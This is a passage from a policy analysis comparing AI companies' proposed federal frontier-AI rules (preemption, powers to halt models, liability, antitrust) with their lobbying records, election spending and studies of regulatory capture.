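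Incident reporting shows how much this change could matter. New York normally requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while Anthropic's June framework would allow 15 days. If Congress chose 15 days and preempted all state rules on the subject, New Yorkers could wait 12 days longer to learn of an incident. If it preempted only weaker rules, New York could keep its deadline, and developers could satisfy both deadlines by meeting the earlier one. That answers much of the complaint about a patchwork of state rules where one rule is simply stricter than another, but not where states require different tests or incompatible forms.

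### Power to stop a model

OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no power to stop a release and sets a deadline for it. If CAISI missed the deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the blueprint, considers the deadline clause a serious weakness because the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has 60 days for each evaluation and enough staff for four at a time, and six developers submit models in the same month. Two models might then reach the public unexamined. CAISI couldn't have blocked them anyway, so the public would lose the published findings and the chance that bad findings would embarrass a developer into delaying its release.

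A deadline is still reasonable, because an agency without one could hold back a model indefinitely by never finishing its review. Khan's alternative is a limited extension. If CAISI could take another 30 days, the developer would know the latest possible date and CAISI would have time to catch up.

Anthropic's June framework lists several ways to block a model without choosing one. An agency could act if a developer hadn't published the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might impose fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

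The first three grounds are valuable because the agency would only have to show that nobody had checked a model properly, not that the model was dangerous. But the framework also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court first, and leaves legislators to choose among all of these, so the resulting law could be strong or weak.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce direct power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

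These are substantial protections for the developer, but an administration could still seriously harm a company in 45 days. Under the bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must consult the department's new head of AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The Secretary must attach a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one. A company that had fallen out with the White House would have reason to worry about both provisions.

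### Liability

OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors," meaning general protections from legal responsibility. That is better than asking for one, but the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections, perhaps for developers that pass an audit. Khan calls this position a stance rather than a standard, since it doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or whether following the federal rules counts as a defense.

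She also questions the blueprint's focus on "severe harms." Liability usually depends on how carefully a defendant behaved, but this wording starts from how much damage the defendant did. If a carelessly tested model helped a fraudster empty 200 pension accounts, it would be unclear whether the victims' losses counted as severe, because the blueprint doesn't define the term.

Anthropic's June framework is more exact. Under it, a developer that followed the federal rules would get no immunity or safe harbor under state law, not even a presumption that it had acted properly. Anthropic could obey every rule in its own plan and still lose a lawsuit. This is a real concession, and it would also give developers a reason to fix dangers the rules had missed.

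The FRONTIER Act's liability shield protects the evaluators. Nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. A hospital that lost its records in an AI cyberattack couldn't recover anything from an evaluator that had merely been careless.

There is a case for this shield, because few organizations would agree to evaluate a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also removes one of the main reasons for evaluators to be thorough, so most of the incentive has to come from the threat of losing their license. A cap on damages might have kept them in business without fully protecting them from liability for negligence. The clause shows that a bill can favor one group even when no AI company wrote it.

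### Limits on rivals' products

OpenAI wants federal agencies to keep frontier systems off government computers unless they have gone through a "recognized safety evaluation," and to avoid buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The principle is hard to object to, but the government is a very large customer, and OpenAI already submits its models to CAISI.

Whether the rule is fair depends on who can get an evaluation. The blueprint doesn't specify who would recognize an evaluation, or whether CAISI would test a foreign model on request. It would have evaluators judge each system as deployed, with its safeguards, "rather than the underlying model in isolation." This suits ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself. An open-weight model has no single deployment, because each user installs it separately and chooses the safeguards. Every agency that wanted to use one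 might therefore need its own evaluation. A government could make the rule fairer by paying to evaluate a few standard installations of the leading open-weight models.

Under the deadline clause, if CAISI ran out of time, the developer could sell its model to the public, but agencies apparently couldn't use it. That restriction would hurt a small developer with one product more than it would hurt OpenAI.

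OpenAI had made a blunter request in its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. It described DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of cheap open-weight models, as state-controlled, and proposed bans on Chinese-made models that it considered a threat to privacy and security. The privacy concern is reasonable when an app sends users' conversations to servers in China. It applies much less to a downloaded model that runs on a customer's own computers, although such a model could still have hidden flaws. Banning both would go further than the privacy argument supports and would remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors from the market. The 2026 version is easier to defend because it applies only to the government and depends on testing rather than nationality.

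Anthropic has a commercial interest in this area too. Its June framework would create channels for reporting "distillation attacks," in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. The copy may lack the original's safeguards and may undercut its price. But a duty to report such attacks is mild compared with a ban on the resulting models.

### Antitrust exemptions

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or jointly limit output, so a company might hesitate to discuss a dangerous flaw with its rivals. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can collaborate on safety, and mentions sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. A regulator would probably want companies to share all of these.

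But the blueprint introduces its examples with the word "including," so other forms of collaboration might qualify. An agreement to postpone new models could count as cooperation on safety, and it would also restrict output. Legislators could reduce the danger by making the list exhaustive, excluding collaboration on prices and customers, and requiring an official to attend the meetings. If they wanted to allow agreements on release timing, they could do so explicitly and have the government approve each one.

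The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed giving developers antitrust relief in exchange for open-weight releases. The idea makes some economic sense because the releases would protect against abuse of the exemption. If the leading companies coordinated to raise prices, customers could switch to the open models.

The trade would reduce safety. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents once its model's weights are public, which makes incident reporting almost useless for that model, and nobody can recall the copies. The trade would be safer if it covered older models whose abilities were already widely available, but those would put less pressure on prices.

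### Which clauses are precise and which are vague

Khan's markup suggests testing any plan by comparing how fully it specifies its different parts. She concludes that OpenAI's blueprint specifies the parts Congress could enact quickly, "preemption above all," far more fully than the definitions and measurements the safety duties depend on.

Her main example is "severe risk," which the blueprint never defines, though its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all use the idea. If a company fired an employee for reporting a severe risk, a court would have to decide whether the risk was severe. Such questions can stay open for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

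To apply the test, a reader can list what the company would have to do and, separately, what it would get, then check each clause for a number, a date, a defined term or a named official. If the benefits have these and the duties don't, the company may have put more effort into the parts that serve its interests.

The test mostly supports Khan when applied to OpenAI's blueprint, but preemption isn't the best example. The blueprint covers it in a single sentence, and Khan warns that the key phrase, "the same frontier safety risks," would invite years of litigation. The blueprint's clearest clauses, which forbid CAISI from blocking a model and let the developer go ahead after a missed deadline, both protect the developer.

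Vague terms can also reflect real uncertainty. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, so an exact limit would be falsely precise. Vagueness is more suspicious when the developer could have copied an existing definition. OpenAI names California's SB 53 as a foundation for its plan, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. Anthropic recommended that definition in its June framework.

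Anthropic's framework gives a different result. It describes in detail its limits on preemption, which would hurt the company somewhat, but only lists options for the power to block models, which might hurt the company a great deal.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On June 12, 2026, users lost access to two of Anthropic's models because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day, as reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export controls normally restrict what reaches foreigners, but according to a commentary from LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), this order amounted to a demand that Anthropic withdraw its Fable model from the public altogether.

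LawAI describes the result as a de facto licensing regime but takes no position on whether the order was wise. That depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. The administration's actions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* notes that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

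The episode gave Anthropic a commercial reason to want a slower and more formal procedure. The public has a reason to want one too, because an administration that can remove a product with little explanation can also use that power to punish a critic or favor a competitor. But a slow procedure would protect a company even if its model really was dangerous.

### Anthropic's October draft

Four months later, Anthropic was circulating its draft bill. CNA outlines how the government could stop a model under the bill, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists the state rules the bill would override.

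| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable catastrophe that is imminent: over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion |
| Sources of the risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model evading its developer's controls |
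| Who can act | An agency, directly or through a court | The Commerce Department, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. |
| Other federal bodies | No bar on their acting | None may suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
| State law | Preempted only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Preempted on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

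Anthropic describes the draft as a translation of the June framework, which is partly true, since going to court and limiting the agency's discretion were both on the June list. But the draft takes the options that restrict the government most and drops the grounds for blocking a release that didn't require proof of danger. Under the June framework, a developer that hired an unqualified evaluator might have had to stop releasing models, but under the October terms, that failure alone wouldn't let the government block anything.

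The draft also does badly on the test of precision. It specifies exactly what harm the government must foresee, which department may act and which court it must use, but some of the penalties for developers are still blank.

#### The threshold

Much of the press criticism was about the figures. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't step in if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths.

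The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures and also requires the risk to be imminent. A low death toll so far doesn't prove that the threshold can't be met, because the draft covers what a model might do next. But it is hard to show in advance that a disaster is imminent, especially when the evidence is a few strange laboratory results.

Anthropic's draft covers fewer dangers than the House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House bill includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft covers these only if they also involve a cyberattack or a loss of control.

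#### The judge and the other agencies

The more important difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, described the conditions in a post reproduced by thezvi. The agency's head would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would give that judgment no deference. The court would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but would have no instruction to consider the harm of letting the model run.

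The choice between the draft and the FRONTIER Act depends on which mistake would be worse. If the government wrongly suspends a safe model, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a tool. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long. If the government waits for a judge while a dangerous model runs, the damage may be permanent. Mowshowitz makes this argument on thezvi and calls for taking the model down first and arguing afterward.

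A law could keep a model offline while its developer gets a prompt hearing. For example, the Commerce Department could suspend a model for seven days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Anthropic's June framework already included a similar provision, under which emergency measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

The bar on other agencies would have done little about the June order, because it came from the Commerce Department, the only body the draft would still allow to act. The requirement to go to a judge would have mattered more. Even so, the bar looks like a direct response to that order. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it "at the drop of a hat."

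Even that protection is uncertain. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said that the blocking power wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the department could repeat the June order without going to a judge. If the draft does prevent that, it takes away more government power than he acknowledged. The final text should settle this, because otherwise a court would have to do so during an emergency.

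The FRONTIER Act has a similar bar, so Anthropic didn't invent the idea. The Act makes the Commerce Department's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bar in Anthropic's draft, as Politico reported it, also covers restrictions made for other reasons.

#### The states

Both texts would preempt state rules on the same three subjects, but Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would also stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their citizens. Eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked a court to halt further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the draft could rule out such an order. Cimino said the draft preserves state common law on liability, so victims of an accident might still collect damages even if a state court had no power to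 prevent it.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, used Anthropic's June condition for preemption against the company. He argued that the draft is weaker than the framework, and in some places weaker than existing state law, so it shouldn't preempt anything. This criticism is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on a theory about Anthropic's motives, and anyone can check it by comparing the texts.

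### The dispute over the draft

Mowshowitz called the draft "unacceptable" and accused Anthropic of putting its business interests and political safety ahead of the public's. In his view, the draft has stronger preemption and transparency rules than the FRONTIER Act but weaker enforcement. He also objected to the timing. Republicans were likely to lose control of Congress in November, and he thought Anthropic was using their last weeks in control to get preemption in exchange for very little.

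He acknowledged in his first post, on thezvi, that he hadn't had time to read the bill and was relying on people who had. His comparison with the FRONTIER Act still agrees fairly well with theirs. His claim about motive is less secure. A company that feared political abuse and a company that wanted to avoid regulation might both insist on a judge, and the June order gave Anthropic good reason to fear political abuse. That fear is a weaker explanation for the limits on state courts, which the administration doesn't control.

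Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was kinder, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and saying Anthropic deserved some credit for going further than other frontier developers. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, especially because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules. After the summer's incidents, he expected new bills to go beyond what was possible in July. He and Calvin largely agree about what the draft contains, but Bullock compares it with what other companies have offered, while Calvin concludes that it would leave the country less protected than existing law does.

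Cimino's reply, which Mowshowitz answered point by point in thezvi, conceded a good deal:

- On preemption, Anthropic would revise the wording to match its June framework more closely. States would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.
- On blocking, he defended a meaningful role for the courts and compared it to the way the government deals with urgent dangers at work. He agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
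- On the threshold, he said that the figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.
- On the summer's incidents, he pointed out that the draft lets a court halt a model's internal use and makes developers report a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

Mowshowitz accepted that halting internal use was a big improvement. Such a halt would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved models OpenAI was still testing. He rejected the comparison with workplace dangers because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Workplace law is also quicker than the comparison might suggest, since a judge can order a dangerous employer to stop before the employer is notified of the case.

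Cimino also gave a practical reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law without it. That may have been true of the Congress he was addressing. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, so a weak first offer pulls the whole negotiation toward it. Democrats, who have largely resisted preemption, then won majorities in both chambers in the election, so from January a company that wants to override state law will probably have to offer more in return.

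## Step four: compare the plan with what the company has lobbied for

A company risks little by publishing a plan that no legislature is about to enact. When a bill is close to passing, the company has to decide what to tell the governor and its lobbyists, and which candidates to fund at the next election. A reader can then check whether the company asked for the thresholds, audit rules and other terms in its plan when it had a real chance of getting them.

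### What goes into a record

The evidence comes in several forms, and some of it costs the company far more than the rest.

| Evidence | What a reader can learn from it | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and published plans | Which rules the company is willing to support in public | Little, unless a bill follows |
| Letters to officials | Which clauses it wants added or removed | Embarrassment, if the letter contradicts the speeches |
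| Positions on bills | Whether it wants a particular text to become law | A good deal if the bill binds it and the vote is still open |
| Lobbying disclosures | How much it spends and which subjects it raises | Money, though not much by these companies' standards |
| Election spending | Which candidates it helps or attacks | Money, and the anger of the candidates it attacks |

How much a company risks by taking a position on a bill depends heavily on timing. A company that endorses a bill before the vote may help pass a law it will have to obey, and it annoys the bill's opponents. If it waits until the governor has signed, it can share the credit without having changed anything. The risk also depends on whom the bill binds, since a company risks little by supporting duties that fall on someone else.

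A company that gives up money or political allies for a position probably wants the result, which a speech alone can't establish. The sacrifice doesn't prove good intentions, though. Philip Morris accepted real burdens in 2009 for a law that it expected to profit from.

### OpenAI's record

When Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, Congress was not close to creating one, but the European Union was already writing its AI Act. A month after the hearing, Time magazine reported, based on documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had urged officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. That label would have brought much heavier duties. The two positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted licenses for systems more capable than GPT-3. Still, OpenAI resisted strict rules that officials were drafting in Europe,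 even though it later supported hypothetical ones in the United States.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, so in practice OpenAI was arguing against any binding rule for the time being.

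In March 2025, OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for collaboration with the federal government, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes. It offered California a similar exchange on August 12, in a letter to Governor Newsom, while the Legislature was considering SB 53. The company's summary of the letter asks the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had done either of two things:

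- entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or
- signed a parallel framework such as the EU's AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

OpenAI had already signed the European code and committed to working with CAISI. If California had agreed, the company could have met the state's rules without doing anything new.

The request was partly reasonable. Requiring the same report in different formats for two governments wastes everyone's time, and OpenAI also wanted the state to spare small developers. It warned against repeating California's 1970 environmental review law, which has made housing much harder to build. But the commitments it wanted California to accept weren't equivalent to SB 53. The CAISI agreement covered tests of abilities relevant to national security. The European code requires a safety framework and incident reports,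 but these go mostly to officials, while SB 53 was mainly meant to make developers publish.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 without the broad exemption, though the law lets the state accept a suitable federal standard for reporting incidents. OpenAI supported the law only after he signed it. A year later, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported," along with New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the audit requirement in a Massachusetts bill. The list is accurate, but it omits that the company spent the summer of 2025 asking for a way around state requirements.

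OpenAI's approach changed in 2026. On June 3, Altman took the company's blueprint to Capitol Hill and met the leaders of both parties. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes OpenAI's "reverse federalism" as a notable departure from earlier Republican attempts to simply override state laws. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were getting ahead of federal preemption and that companies were growing impatient. If that account is right, OpenAI began to praise state laws partly because it had failed to stop them.

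*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 15, 2026) welcomed the California, New York and Illinois laws but warned other states against "policy creep." Lehane didn't want states to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better. Eight weeks later, he endorsed four California bills, one of which has the state designate organizations to make technical assessments of AI risk. He still preferred that the federal government do this, but said California could help until Congress acted.

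Only one of the four bills puts its main duties on companies like OpenAI:

- SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the outside organizations that assess or audit AI.
- AB 1864 makes companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines for making it, follow federal screening standards.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.

Lehane describes SB 1119 as building on protections that ChatGPT already had. By the time he endorsed the four bills, the Legislature had passed them all and only the governor's decision remained. Newsom could still veto them, as he had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage, but the endorsements placed little burden on OpenAI. Its August request to widen SB 53 would have burdened it more, because the new duties would have applied to its own training runs.

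Lehane said that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities." Throughout the record, the company has preferred federal rules to state ones, but it has changed its position on how strict the rules should be and what states may do in the meantime.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic was more favorable to SB 1047 than OpenAI was, but it also asked legislators to weaken the bill. In July 2024, it offered its support if they made certain changes. It wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and to drop a planned state agency. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he wasn't certain.

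The company took a much bigger political risk in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Most technology companies were trying to win the administration's favor at the time. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the measure. The company declined to comment. White House officials complained at a meeting about Anthropic's efforts and its hiring of former Biden officials. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

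Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is the best evidence in either company's record of a developer acting against its immediate interests. The moratorium would have spared Anthropic from every state's AI rules, and opposing it had already angered officials in a government that could do the company serious harm. Albergotti thought that AI researchers might find the company more principled and want to work there, and that a later president might be friendlier, but those benefits were distant and uncertain.

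Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the Legislature's final vote. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company still preferred federal rules but wouldn't wait for them, and cited the lessons of SB 1047. The endorsement was riskier than OpenAI's later support because the bill could still have failed. The law did not require much new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and test results for its models.

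The company's proposals then became stricter. In July 2025 it asked for transparency, which it presented as an interim step, and in June 2026 it proposed that government should have legal authority to block dangerous models. Talks over a Senate bill give some idea of how much government power the company would accept in practice. According to sources who spoke to Punchbowl News, whose report Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarizes, three senators had nearly agreed on a bill to deal with the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company reportedly wanted two changes:

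- The bill should require public disclosure of the risks from its systems.
- It should not give the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, meaning a continuing power to obtain or issue orders that stop a company from doing something.

The disclosure request would have bound Anthropic more tightly. Anthropic's objection to the injunction power is harder to reconcile with the June framework, and whether the two conflict largely depends on what "ongoing injunction power" meant. If the department could have issued orders on its own authority, Anthropic was asking for a judge, as it did in its October draft. If the department would have had to go to court for each order, Anthropic was resisting something close to what its own draft proposed. Its federal affairs lead, quoted in thezvi, said the aim was for Commerce to ask a federal court to block a model, "backed by an independent evaluator's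 assessment." That fits the first interpretation better, but he said it while defending the October draft against heavy criticism.

The Punchbowl report also relies on unnamed sources, any of whom might have wanted to blame Anthropic for the delay. By September 29, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described it as unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. The stalled talks don't show that Anthropic killed the bill, since senators had plenty of other reasons to disagree and three of them could choose to proceed despite one company's objection.

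Even so, in this episode, as with SB 1047, Anthropic accepted or sought disclosure and resisted giving officials more power to act before a catastrophe. Readers should therefore not assume that the company will fight for the strongest version of the blocking power that the June framework describes.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have published fewer detailed plans, so there is less to compare with their lobbying. Both opposed SB 1047. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying it went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but complained that European rules could slow AI development there. The two companies have also diverged on federal oversight. Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a testing body in 2026, while Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a national regulator.

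A company that says little in public and works through lobbyists or trade associations may have just as much influence as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published enough to contradict themselves. Treating the quieter company more leniently because it has made fewer statements would be a mistake. The best place to start is its spending.

### What the lobbying filings show

Companies that lobby the US government must report every quarter how much they spent and on what subjects. Anthropic registered for the first time in 2023. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) gives its spending that autumn as at least $50,000 for the quarter, against $5.1 million for Meta and $3 million for Google. In the first three quarters of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a new company record every time:

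| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic had spent more on lobbying by the end of June than in the whole of 2025.

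The larger companies still spend more. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and Google spent $3.6 million. In early 2026, Google's parent Alphabet had 88 lobbyists and Meta had 86, according to Fortune (2026). But those companies also lobby about taxes, privacy, children's safety and copyright, so their totals don't show how much they spent on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) tried to isolate the AI work and found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from it in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders.

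Comparing companies also requires care, because they can define lobbying differently. Infobae reports that Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The headline total of $7.5 million for the three companies came from a watchdog group, but the companies' own filings for the quarter add up to $5.79 million.

The list of subjects in a lobbying filing is often more useful than the total spent. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filing for the third quarter of 2026 includes antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors. The company's blueprint had asked briefly and vaguely for "legal certainty" on this point, and the filing confirms that its lobbyists were working on it.

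A filing doesn't show which side a company took, however. Anthropic reported contacts about the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data center developers pay for the electricity their centers use. The filing would look the same whether Anthropic supported the bill, opposed it or asked for an exception. Exame notes that a listed subject doesn't identify a company's position on a clause, and that a reported expense doesn't show that the lobbying worked. Readers need letters and public endorsements to learn a company's position.

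### The AI committees in the 2026 election

Election spending usually shows which side the spender is on, because an advertisement supports or attacks someone. Much of the AI money in 2026 went through super PACs, and two rival networks dominated that spending. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It favors light federal regulation. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter rules. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* summarizes their main disagreement as whether one national system should override state laws or states should keep their own safeguards.

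| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a developer | Brockman and his wife gave $25 million | Amodei gave $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |

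Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzes federal records and finds that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on the Bores race, which is slightly less than the committees' figures suggest and over 40% of the networks' total spending on the primaries. The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

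OpenAI lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but a committee funded by its president, Greg Brockman, helped to end the congressional campaign of Bores, who sponsored the act. Although Brockman gave his own money, which OpenAI doesn't control, his $25 million was more than six times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. He later dropped plans to give the committee another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, which suggests that they didn't see his donations as a purely private matter.

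Anthropic's connection to Public First deserves the same scrutiny. Sledge reports that the company forbade the related nonprofit to use its gift on elections. That restriction helps, but if Anthropic pays for a group's research and staff, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. Anthropic may be buying goodwill with the people who will write the rules for AI companies, though it isn't simply buying leniency, since Public First also supports candidates who want stricter rules for companies like Anthropic.

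Federal filings cover only part of this money. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly. The network also has a nonprofit that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. The two networks also do not account for all the money that technology executives spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mostly for Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million.

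Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. His claim is inconsistent with the totals for the two networks, though the wider giving by technology billionaires partly supports it.

Election spending has also not reliably won politicians over to donors' positions. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the committee's donors oppose. It is therefore safer to treat election spending as evidence of what donors want than of what they will get.

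### Two studies of industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) tries to look at the industry as a whole instead of one company at a time. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in Congress, universities, think tanks or foundations, and a few were in Europe. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

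Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that the industry would get weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One thought that companies weren't yet trying to shut competitors out, because they had not made their products a commercial success. Another thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The third, a former congressional staffer, described large companies getting their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them, which is closer to the case of the London weavers and Magna Carta.

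The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what officials worry about and which remedies they consider. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Wei and colleagues also observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company's record should therefore include lobbying by the associations it belongs to, since a company can endorse a bill while its association lobbies against it.

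Interviews are a sensible way to study private meetings, but they collect opinions about influence and can't measure it. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. The results also describe early 2024, when none of the countries studied was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The argument that companies had too little business to protect is much weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI earn billions of dollars a year.

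Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology and "ethics washing," or posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from stories they had collected themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act.

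They found 249 instances, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one. The most common justification, in 16% of all the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. They conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

The numbers can't show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they don't try to measure its extent. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the stories the researchers had collected but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, and another pair of readers might have reached different answers.

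The two studies also use the word "capture" differently. Wei and colleagues use it only when industry influence has produced a policy that harms the public interest. Birhane and colleagues apply it to the methods of influence, whatever the result. Under their scheme, a meeting between Anthropic and senators could count as lobbying whether the company asked for tougher disclosure rules or for none. Their list of methods can help a reader notice how a company is trying to influence policy, but the reader still has to find out what the company asked for and whether granting it would harm the public.

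### Explaining a reversal

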